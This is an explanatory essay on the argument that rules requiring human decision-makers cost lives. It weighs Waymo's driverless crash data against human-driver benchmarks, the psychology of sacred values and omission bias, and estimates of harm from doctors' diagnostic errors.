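# Arguments that insisting on human decision-makers costs lives and welfare

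## What does the argument say?

A human-decision requirement is a law, rule or norm under which a person must make or approve a decision even where a machine could make it alone. Such requirements are in force or proposed in road transport, medicine and public administration. According to the cost-in-lives argument, they are wrong because people die or suffer who would have been spared if machines had decided. Some opponents reply that advocates have miscounted the people harmed. Others reply that certain decisions belong to humans regardless of how many people are harmed.

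The argument reached a wide public in December 2025, when the New York Times printed *The Data on Self-Driving Cars Is Clear. We Have to Change Course*, an essay by Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon and senior medical officer at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system. The essay drew on crash data from Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, and centred on a comparison with clinical trials. In a passage that the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) reprints in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Slotkin wrote that researchers stop a trial early when a treatment does unexpected harm, and that they also stop one "for overwhelming benefit", because it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo.

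A clinical trial randomly assigns each patient to the new treatment or to a control group, which gets a placebo or the old treatment. Partway through, a committee reviews the results, and *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* says this committee should preferably be independent. If one group is doing far better, continuing the trial means knowingly withholding the better treatment from the other. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* describes an imaginary trial that ends with 200 deaths in one group and five in the other. Critics would rightly complain that the difference must have shown much earlier and that many of the 200 need not have died. In Slotkin's comparison, human drivers are the control group, and a city that keeps driverless cars out is withholding the better treatment.

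Schneier compared this with an argument that uses the same analogy to reach the opposite conclusion. A writer who co-wrote the then forthcoming book *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* said that a drug trial with as many deaths as the testing of driverless cars would surely have been halted. That misdescribes the usual rule. People often die in cancer trials, and a monitoring committee looks at whether more of them die with the drug than without it. The writer does have a point about procedure, since a drug company must account for deaths in its trial even if the patients would have died anyway, but having to investigate deaths doesn't mean having to stop the trial.

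Slotkin's own use of the analogy is weaker in two places. First, stopping a trial early on a favourable result can exaggerate the benefit. A trial is most likely to cross the stopping line during a lucky run, so the trials that stop early are disproportionately the lucky ones. *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early* (Liu and Garrison, 2022) simulated a million trials to measure this effect. The problem is worst when events are few, but Waymo's reported advantage has grown as its cars have driven more miles. The second weakness, the lack of an independent committee, is probably more serious. Axios reported in *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* that Waymo employees wrote the study on which the medical case mainly rests. Schneier remarked that the essay "honestly sounds like it was paid for by Waymo"; Slotkin told Axios that he takes no pay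 for his advocacy and has no financial interest in any company in the field.

In May 2026 Slotkin and Eric Topol, a cardiologist and writer on medical technology, turned the essay into a campaign. They organised *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America's Road Deaths*, published by Doximity, a network for clinicians, with 18 other founding signatories, including a former Surgeon General. The letter cites a 92% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse, and says that when a medical intervention shows a benefit of that size, "we work to change the standard of care." It asks Congress and the federal road-safety regulator to make every operator report miles driven as well as crashes, with independent audits. It also asks states and cities to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules that follow the evidence, and names New York, Massachusetts, Washington state,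 Minnesota and Washington, D.C. as places that have blocked driverless cars or are trying to. It asks for planning for drivers who will lose their jobs. It does not ask anyone to give up driving, and lifting a requirement for human drivers is a smaller step than banning them.

Some supporters go further. Daniel Kraft, a physician who signed the letter, told the health-business newsletter Hospitalogy (2026) that Congress should create a board for transport like those that monitor clinical trials. It would have the power to halt unsafe tests of driverless cars, and also to stop the "human-driver placebo arm" once the benefit is overwhelming. The newsletter's author, Blake Madden, concludes that the burden of proof now lies with those who would keep the cars out. The journalist John Stossel wrote in Reason in July 2026 that politicians who slow the cars' arrival "have blood on their hands."

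### The premises and the formula

Without the medical analogy, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Human decisions in some field cause a large toll of death or suffering.
2. Machines would cause less harm in the same conditions.
3. The human-decision requirement is what keeps the machines out.
4. Nothing that the requirement protects outweighs the loss.

Therefore the requirement should go.

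Most of the rhetoric is about the number of deaths. Hospitalogy compares the daily road deaths to an airliner falling out of the sky every day, and Stossel compares them to the combined victims of three serial killers. The claim that machines would do less harm is harder to support, because it requires an estimate of the rate of harm that human decision-makers would have caused in the same places and conditions. Much of the letter is about reporting rules for this reason, since a count of crashes can't be compared with that human rate without the number of miles driven.

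Advocates argue least for the claim that the requirement is what prevents automated systems from being used. A city may have no driverless taxis because the law forbids them, because it snows there, or because no company has cars to spare. In the second and third cases, repealing the law would save nobody. The last premise is moral, so crash data cannot establish it.

The first three premises combine into a formula for what a requirement costs over a year:

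cost = N × (r − m) × s

Here N is the number of decisions, r the rate of harm under the requirement, m the rate of harm when machines decide, and s the share of decisions that would move to machines if the requirement were removed.

A large number of deaths under human drivers does not by itself show that banning driverless cars does harm. Suppose that in an invented country with such a ban, people make a billion car trips a year and human drivers kill 1,000 people, or one per million trips. If machines would kill 0.2 people per million trips and take over a tenth of all trips, the ban causes 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 80, extra deaths a year. If machines would kill at the same rate as people, the ban makes no difference to the number of deaths. If they would kill 1.2 people per million trips, the ban saves 20 lives a year. If they are very safe but no company wants to operate there, the ban has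 no effect. The same ban could do more harm in a smaller country with 100 million trips and only 100 deaths a year. If machines there would kill 0.1 people per million trips and take over every trip, the ban would cause 90 extra deaths a year.

In the formula, r and m have to describe the decisions that would actually shift from humans to machines. If driverless taxis would mostly replace slow daytime trips, on which human drivers kill few people, then using the national average for r overstates the deaths caused by the ban.

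### A ban, an approver, a right to ask

People who defend "human decision-makers" may be defending any of three rules, and the formula comes out differently for each.

The simplest case is a ban on machine decisions. Luis Sepulveda, a New York state senator, has proposed one for taxis and other hired cars. His bill, as quoted by Stossel, would bar automated systems from driving them unless a person sits at the wheel, "engaged in the task of driving". Under a ban, r is the human rate and s can be large. Slotkin's argument fits this case best.

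When a rule requires human approval, the machine does the work but its result takes effect only once a person agrees. Many people want something like this. In *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*, a December 2025 interview carried by NHPR, Ailsa Chang told Slotkin that she wanted a human able to intervene in risky situations, and asked whether that was illogical. He called it a natural tendency to fear what we think we cannot control, and compared it to the confidence of people who drive after two drinks. His answer is a little quick, because a human check might catch real errors. Under this rule r is the rate for person and machine together, and only measurement can show whether it is lower or higher than the machine's rate alone. Approval also takes time. Slotkin's later essay, *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes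 a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before crossing intersections with dead traffic lights. The requests came faster than the staff could clear them, and cars stood blinking in the road. Waymo had designed this precaution itself and nobody was hurt, but a hospital or benefits office with too few approvers could have the same queue with worse results.

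When people have a right to ask for a human, the machine still decides by default. For example, if a bank's software turns down a loan, the applicant can insist that a person review the decision. Only the people who ask are affected, so s is small. They also bear most of the risk of a worse decision, whereas a bad driver puts pedestrians at risk. The argument about lost lives is weakest here, and someone could consistently want to end the ban but keep this right.

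### Values that people will not trade

Psychologists have studied the kind of resistance that the argument meets, and their terms help to sort its opponents. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite worth, so that weighing it against ordinary goods is itself an offence. For example, someone who works out what a friend is worth in dollars has failed as a friend, whatever the figure. Tetlock and colleagues caution that members of a community may not act on the sacred values it declares.

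Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, use the term "protected value" for anything that an individual says we must not give up, however great the benefit. For example, a shopper might refuse to buy clothes sewn by children at any discount, even if the offer doesn't offend them.

A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one such as money or convenience, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other. Tetlock and colleagues wrote a hospital story in both versions. In the taboo version, an administrator can spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or keep the money for equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, two dying boys need the same liver. The clinicians' letter mentions both the deaths and an economic and quality-of-life toll of more than $1 trillion a year. Someone who holds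 human authority sacred is likely to see weighing it against money as a taboo trade-off and weighing it against lives as a tragic one, so the deaths are the better argument for advocates to use with that person.

Omission bias is the habit of judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but sometimes kills too. Any vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000 is the safer choice, but on average people would vaccinate their own child only if it killed no more than five or six. Most subjects showed no bias, so a minority accounts for the gap. Ritov and Baron write that any principle that excuses the worse omission "will have a price in lives". A later meta-analysis of 21 samples, *Action and Inaction in Moral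 Judgments and Decisions* (2022), put the overall effect at 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error, and found it stronger for blame than for decisions. A regulator who approves a self-driving car that then kills someone has acted, and can expect more blame than one who keeps a deadlier rule requiring human drivers.

The deadlier rule's victims are also harder to picture. They are statistical victims, people who will be harmed but whom nobody can name in advance, such as whoever will die on the road next Tuesday. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, contrast such victims with "baby Jessica", a toddler who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in 1987. Her family received over $700,000 in donations, though similar sums spent on preventive care could have saved many more children. In the dispute over driverless taxis, the identified people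 are mostly on one side. Sepulveda can point to the drivers in his Bronx district, and he reminded Stossel of a child whom a Waymo car had struck in California (uninjured, according to Stossel). Nobody will ever be able to identify the people whom the cars would save.

Bias and vagueness of this sort may complicate the argument, but they do not refute it. Neither does a defender who gives human control only limited weight, and would keep the rule if it led to ten deaths a year but not a thousand. Such a person accepts the argument's method and only needs to know how many deaths the rule causes. Sepulveda seems to hold this view. He defends his bill by citing the loss of more than 100,000 jobs and doubts that machines drive better, but he also says of Waymo, "let them pay for the disruption to the labor force," which suggests he is willing to bargain.

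Someone who defends an inviolable rule, however, can accept the death toll, the comparison and the effect of the law, and still deny the last premise, whether the toll is 80 or 80,000. This objection is consequence-insensitive, meaning that its holder would keep it even if the machines proved safe and beneficial, so better data cannot answer it. It is the only position for which the formula's result makes no difference.

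Baron and Leshner doubt that a society could protect any one value without limit in practice, since doing so would use up the resources that everything else needs. They also give a more modest reason for rules without exceptions, which utilitarian philosophers have offered since Mill: when justified exceptions are rare and people are bad at spotting them, everyone does better by never making any. For example, nearly all political terrorists believe that they serve the greater good, but essentially none have proved right, so it is better never to attempt terrorism. A legislature might likewise keep humans in charge without exception because it expects companies and officials to be wrong too often about which machines are safe. The rule would then depend on that prediction, and reliable independent testing could overturn it.

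If a defender of the rule really won't trade human authority for anything else, the advocate can only reply that the same person very likely won't trade away human life either. The choice is then a tragic trade-off between the two, and keeping the rule doesn't avoid it.

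## How many deaths would replacing human drivers prevent?

The argument that insisting on human decision-makers causes avoidable deaths has more data behind it in road transport than in any other field. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, down from 39,254 the year before (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles driven. NHTSA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) reports a further decline, with an estimated 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, a rate of 1.02.

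Few people dispute the number of road deaths. It is harder to estimate how many of those people would have lived if machines had been driving, and nearly all the evidence comes from one company.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death than human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. They also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 82% fewer that caused any injury. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault.

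Those percentages depend on the human benchmark, the rate of harm human drivers would have caused in the same conditions. Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. It then keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that hits somebody after 100 miles has done as badly as either of them, yet it would look twice as bad compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

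NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor contact. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the unreported ones. It doesn't adjust the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

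Finally, Waymo weights the benchmark by where its cars drive, because taxis spend much of their time in crowded districts, which have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. After this step, the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark understates the cars' advantage if they work more late hours than ordinary drivers do, and overstates it if they work fewer.

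Multiplying the benchmark rate by Waymo's mileage gives the number of crashes to expect from human drivers. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, a 95% reduction, which implies that about 58 were expected and three happened. The city figures imply that two of the three were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix. Luck could have lowered such a small count somewhat. If the 58 is right, the usual calculation for rare events (a Poisson interval) allows a true reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, since Waymo takes injury severity from the police report and sets a case aside as unknown if the report hasn't arrived. Five late additions would still leave a reduction of 86%.

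The method has passed peer review, though reviewers check a method without collecting the data again. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, applied it to the first 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction where vehicles meet at intersections. Waymo's newer figures show the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 intersection crashes with injuries, while human drivers would have had 404. The reduction is much smaller for crashes where one vehicle runs into the back of another, with 88 injury crashes compared with 169 expected. Those rear-end crashes are now nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

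In most of these crashes, the other driver probably hit the Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports from every company that runs automated cars. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. An outside study found that Waymo's cars get rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers. The evidence so far is therefore against some critics' suspicion that driverless cars cause these collisions by braking abruptly.

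### A check from outside the company

That study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The main difficulty, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), was deciding which incidents to count. Federal rules long required companies to report scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to report, such as a car's underside touching the ground as it turned into a parking lot.

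Lead author Eric Teoh and his colleagues removed hundreds of duplicates from the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed from 2021 to 2024. They also dropped incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or weren't really crashes. That left 736 crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted any crash that set off an airbag, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

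Only 22% of the 736 passed. Of these, 89 involved a Waymo, and no human was supervising in 64 of the 89. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all reportable crashes and 81% lower for crashes with injuries.

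The weakest part of the comparison is the researchers' judgement about what a reasonable person would report, but they would have to be badly wrong for it to matter. Human drivers would have about 203 reportable crashes over 50 million miles. For Waymo's driverless cars to have had as many, the researchers must have wrongly discarded about 139 driverless Waymo crashes, which is a quarter of all the crashes they discarded from all the companies together.

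The results by city differ more than the totals do.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | Waymo: serious injury or death, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −90% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −94% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −100% | −71% |
| Austin | −84% | −100% | +4% |
| Atlanta | −87% | −100% | not studied |

Austin's figure in the last column comes from a small sample. San Francisco's results are harder to explain, because the city has Waymo's best result for injuries but a much weaker one from the Insurance Institute. The two columns measure different things over different years, and the Institute's includes crashes that only damaged property. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, nearly as high as the Institute's 4.06 for all reportable crashes. The correction for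 unreported injuries and the weighting toward crowded districts probably explain much of why Waymo's benchmark is so high. The two sources almost agree on injuries, but the Institute's 68% is the better choice for a legislator who wants a cautious number.

The Institute did its own analysis, but it relied on Waymo for both the crash reports and the mileage, which no rule obliges the company to publish. Jang had a language model identify which vehicle had struck the other from the companies' descriptions of crashes. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven, apparently because it followed the slant of the companies' wording. The Institute's president, David Harkey, said that the present reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The audits requested in the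 clinicians' open letter would deal with this problem.

### Empty cars, drunk drivers and other companies

Crashes involving driverless cars injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. Jang calculates that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with a passenger, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

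An empty car has no occupants to injure, which weakens the claim that driverless crashes are less severe more than the claim that there are fewer of them. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags are down by as much as crashes that cause injuries. An empty car can also hurt a pedestrian as easily as a full one can, and there were seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark.

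Robotaxis also drive some miles empty, so the safety gain per mile driven overstates the gain per mile that passengers travel. If half of Waymo's miles carried no passenger, each mile of passenger travel would take two miles of driving, and an 82% reduction per mile driven would shrink to 64% per mile travelled. That is still a large improvement, but advocates rarely make the adjustment.

Another complaint is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. One reader of Schneier's blog wrote that bad or impaired drivers are orders of magnitude worse than good ones. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, including those drivers. That answer is fair for deciding whether to lift a ban, but a careful driver deciding whether to give up driving needs a comparison with other careful drivers.

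Even if drunk, distracted and exhausted drivers caused half of the 58 serious crashes in the benchmark while driving hardly any of the miles, sober and attentive drivers would still have 29, compared with Waymo's three. In a rougher check, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars.

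Neither comparison quite fits a law like the one Luis Sepulveda has proposed in New York, which covers taxis and other hired cars. The relevant human drivers are taxi drivers, who may well be sober more often than the public but may also be more tired. According to Waymo, no public source gives both their crashes and their mileage.

The results also apply only to Waymo. The Institute found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, which General Motors owned, and ten involving Zoox, but could not calculate a rate for either because neither company published its mileage. A law that stopped requiring a human driver would let every company operate driverless cars based on Waymo's record alone. This is a good reason to base permission on each company's published results, but a poor reason to exclude Waymo, which has published its own.

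### Why deaths are harder to count

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths. It says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference, and it groups deaths with injuries that police class as incapacitating. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. That estimate is rough because the national rate includes rural highways and freeways.

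At least two people died in crashes involving Waymo's cars in 2025, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. In both crashes, someone else ran into the Waymo. Two deaths, when three would be expected at the human rate, are almost no evidence either way. A car with a tenth of the human death rate or twice the human rate could produce the same result.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimates that driverless cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions, before anyone could be sure how reliable they were. The low end assumes that the cars cause no deaths. Over a distance in which human drivers cause an average of three deaths, the chance that they would cause none is e⁻³, or about 5%. A driverless fleet that covers the same distance without a death is therefore,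 with 95% confidence, no deadlier than human drivers. At the human rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance is 272 million miles.

Waymo has now driven almost that far, but its record isn't perfect, so it needs more miles. If its cars prevent 80% of deaths, the difference would be clear after about 900 million miles, over which human drivers would have caused ten deaths and Waymo's cars two. Kalra and Paddock expected the fleets of 2016 to take decades or centuries to drive such distances. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars were covering more than four million miles a week. At that pace, they would reach 900 million miles in about three years.

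Until then, the claim that driverless cars save lives is a reasonable inference from injury data. Speeding, drunk driving, distraction and unfastened seat belts are the leading causes of fatal crashes, and Waymo designs its cars to avoid speeding and to require seat belts. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash and 82% when it replaced the other driver, though Waymo built the simulation itself.

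Injuries would be a bad guide to deaths if a machine had few ordinary crashes but a small number of terrible ones. Waymo's record so far limits how large this problem could be. Fatal crashes count as serious, and Waymo has had three serious crashes, so at most three were fatal, leaving aside any cases still waiting for a police report.

### Deploying early or waiting

Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complained that people have expected driverless cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, had tried to estimate how many deaths that attitude could cause in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy of allowing driverless cars once they were 10%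 safer than people with policies of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The early policy saved more lives across a wide range of assumptions, and in some scenarios it saved over half a million more over several decades.

Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars would do a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save ten lives a year. If cars that are 90% safer arrive after ten years, they would save 90 lives a year whether the country had adopted the earlier cars or waited. Adopting the earlier cars would therefore save 100 more people over those ten years.

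Waiting can save more lives only if starting early delays the better cars, for instance because a run of crashes turns the public against the technology. In the invented country, a backlash that kept driverless cars off the road for little more than a year would cancel out all 100 lives saved by starting early. So the argument for an early start depends heavily on how people react to the first deaths, which is harder to model than crash rates.

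Since 2017 there has been one real test of this. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. In the backlash, California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later closed the business. The backlash did not stop driverless cars in general, and Waymo kept expanding in the same city, but a worse crash might have had a different result.

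Kalra and Groves modelled a choice between allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers and waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waymo has not really presented that choice, because its cars were never just 10% better. Jang summarises an analysis of their first 7.1 million miles, which already showed 80% fewer injury crashes. On city streets, the cars now reduce injuries by more than 75% and serious injuries by more than 90%. A city that still keeps them out is setting a stricter standard than any in the RAND model, unless it doubts the data or thinks its own roads are different.

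### Streets that Waymo knows, and freeways

A city could reasonably think its roads are different. Waymo's comparison covers mapped streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. The comparison is fair for those streets because the benchmark covers them too, but it is a poor guide to a country road in Minnesota in January.

Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to new cities with similar weather. Waymo reported that its cars in Atlanta had 86% fewer injury crashes in their first 5.4 million miles. Carol Flannagan, a road-safety researcher at the University of Michigan, said in the same announcement that the consistency across places strengthens the conclusions. Waymo also said that its cars had no serious crashes over that distance, while a typical driver would have had about 1.2, but these numbers are too small for the comparison to mean much.

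California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported this in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), along with Waymo's statement that there were no injuries or collisions. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued service on city streets, where its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week.

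Opponents can fairly say that no crash rate would have revealed this fault, because a car that drives into a construction site without hitting anyone isn't counted as a crash, even though it puts the workers there in danger. Several cars also made the same mistake, which is a different kind of risk from one driver's lapse.

The incident does not undermine the results for city streets, because Waymo leaves freeways out of both sides of its comparison, saying it hasn't driven enough freeway miles to compare. California's response matched the evidence fairly well. It barred Waymo from roads where nobody can yet say whether the cars are safer and still allowed it on roads where the data are good. Someone who believes that insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths could consistently support that order.

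### From rates to lives

The formula for the number of deaths that replacing human drivers would prevent uses the number of miles driven, the death rates for human and automated driving, and the share of driving that would be automated. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, according to NHTSA. At that rate, they drive as many miles in 43 minutes as Waymo's driverless cars had driven in total up to June 2026.

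If machines did all of that driving and caused 80% fewer deaths, about 29,000 fewer people would die each year. A 95% reduction would prevent nearly 35,000 deaths a year, and a 50% reduction about 18,000. These are upper limits, because they depend on the cars doing as well on rural highways as in Phoenix and on everyone giving up driving.

Driverless cars save very few lives today by comparison. Waymo's fleet now covers about 200 million miles a year. Human drivers would cause two or three deaths over that distance at the national rate, so the fleet probably prevents about two. It prevents more injuries than deaths. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one serious crash every eight days, or about 45 a year.

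The death toll of an actual ban lies somewhere in between. NHTSA estimates that 2,404 people died in 2025 on the roads of the four states and Washington, D.C. that the clinicians' letter criticises. All five have death rates below the national average, and the rate in Massachusetts is about half the average, so driverless cars would prevent fewer deaths in these places than national figures suggest. If they took over 5% of the driving there and prevented 80% of the associated deaths, they would save about 96 people a year, or about 19 if they took over 1%. At least three of the five (Minnesota, Massachusetts and New York) have snowy winters, which makes the lower share more likely for now.

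These estimates assume that people would travel as much as before, but cheap driverless rides might put more cars on the road. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased. This understates its case. If a driverless mile brings 18% of the injury crashes of a human one, then replacing one human mile with a driverless mile would allow about four and a half extra driverless miles before injuries rose. The concern is stronger when the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus, because the bus runs anyway and the driverless trip only adds risk.

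Many critics would rather put the effort into cheaper remedies. The transport writer David Zipper has argued for measures such as lower speeds and better public transit, which need no new technology. Readers of Schneier's blog made similar points, and one proposed stricter licensing and curvier roads to slow drivers down. Schneier himself called the arguments for and against driverless cars "compelling" and expected good policy to be hard to work out.

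The critics are right that other factors have changed the number of road deaths far more than driverless cars have. Annual deaths fell by about 6,600 between 2021 and 2025, partly because a surge during the pandemic ended, and driverless cars can account for only a handful of that drop. Waymo answers that a city can have both driverless cars and lower speed limits, since private investors pay for its cars and lower limits make its passengers safer too.

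Waymo's answer is better on the narrow question of a ban, because forbidding driverless taxis doesn't lower a speed limit or pay for a bus. The critics' remedies would make a ban less deadly, because fewer people would die in crashes with human drivers. If slower streets halved road deaths in the five places the letter names, keeping driverless cars to 0% of the driving rather than 5% would lead to about 48 extra deaths a year instead of 96.

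## How many people are harmed by doctors' diagnostic errors, and does AI make fewer?

Diagnostic errors may kill about ten times as many Americans as road crashes do, though the number is much less certain. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 371,000 Americans a year die because doctors miss a dangerous disease or recognise it too late, and that another 424,000 are permanently disabled.

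The 371,000 is an estimate reached by multiplying several figures together, not a count of individual people. Police file a report on a fatal crash, but a missed diagnosis may leave no trace in the records. The patient was also already ill, so it can be hard to tell whether the error or the illness caused the harm.

### How the estimate works

Newman-Toker and colleagues began with 15 diseases that often kill or disable people when doctors miss them: five vascular diseases such as stroke, five infections such as sepsis, and five cancers. For each disease, they took the number of new cases a year from hospital discharge records or cancer registries. They multiplied it by the share of cases that doctors miss or diagnose late, which they drew from 47 clinical studies. They then multiplied the result by the share of those errors that end in death or in permanent damage at least as bad as losing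 an eye.

About 952,000 Americans a year had a stroke. Doctors missed 17.5% of these strokes, or about 166,000, and about 94,000 of those patients died or were permanently disabled as a result.

The average error rate was 11.1%, ranging from 1.5% for heart attacks to 62% for spinal abscesses, which are infections beside the spinal cord. But spinal abscesses are so rare that missing most of them seriously harms only about 5,000 people a year. Misdiagnosis of stroke, sepsis, pneumonia, lung cancer and blood clots in the veins seriously harms a total of 308,000.

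The 15 diseases together accounted for 403,000 serious harms. Newman-Toker and colleagues then added every other vascular disease, infection and cancer, assuming that doctors miss these at the average rate for their category, which brought the total to 603,000. Earlier clinical studies had suggested that the three categories make up 75.8% of all serious harm from misdiagnosis, so they divided by 0.758 and got 795,000. Almost half of that total comes from diseases outside the original 15. They counted 46.7% of the 795,000 harms as deaths.

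Newman-Toker and colleagues give a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000 serious harms. The range covers only harms from diseases that doctors missed, not harms from treatment for diseases that patients didn't have.

### What critics dispute

The least reliable number in the estimate is the share of errors that do serious harm. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, trace it to five studies that together recorded 1,216 errors, of which 374 (30.8%) led to death or permanent disability. Newman-Toker and colleagues adjusted this percentage for the severity of each disease, but they used it in every calculation. In two of the five studies, researchers asked doctors to recall an error, and doctors are likely to recall the disastrous ones. In two others, researchers selected patient records that showed warning signs of harm. Both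 methods would tend to inflate the share. The fifth study used voluntary incident reports and probably underestimated it.

A lower percentage would greatly reduce the total. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, 52 of 347 hospital patients had a diagnostic error, and five of those 52 (9.6%) suffered major harm. Using 9.6% instead of 30.8% would reduce the total from 795,000 to about 248,000. But five patients are far too few to establish the right percentage, and the two studies may define serious harm differently.

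Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues also doubt that missing a patient's secondary disease does as much damage as missing the main one. Counting only main diagnoses cuts the total to 549,000 serious harms, including about 256,000 deaths. They think this total is probably closer to the truth but still very large.

Earlier estimates of deaths from medical error have held up less well. In 2016 Martin Makary and Michael Daniel put the number in American hospitals at 251,454 a year. Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, replied that this was simply the average of four older estimates, three of which came from studies with nine to 14 deaths each. The figure also implied that error causes about a third of all hospital deaths, which few clinicians would believe.

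A federal review in 2022 attributed 250,000 deaths a year to errors in emergency departments alone. *An incorrect report on emergency department diagnostic errors* (ACEP Now, 2023) pointed out that the estimate came from three small studies of 1,758 patients in Spain, Switzerland and Canada. According to Robert Glatter, an emergency physician quoted in *Emergency physicians take issue with AHRQ errors report* (MDedge), the reviewers extrapolated the figure from a single death in Canada in 2004. Emergency physicians' organisations wrote in a joint letter, published by the trainees' association EMRA (2022), that a diagnosis can also change after admission without any error. For example, an emergency physician may rightly write "chest pain" after ruling out the deadly causes, and leave the exact cause to later tests.

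These complaints largely don't apply to Newman-Toker and colleagues. They took error rates for five of their diseases from the same federal review, but those rates came from other, better studies.

Doctors who review deaths one at a time get much lower numbers. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* pools eight studies in which physicians read the records of 12,503 people who had died in hospital. The physicians judged 3.1% of the deaths preventable, which would mean about 22,165 a year in the United States. About 7,150 of those would be patients who could otherwise have expected to live more than three months.

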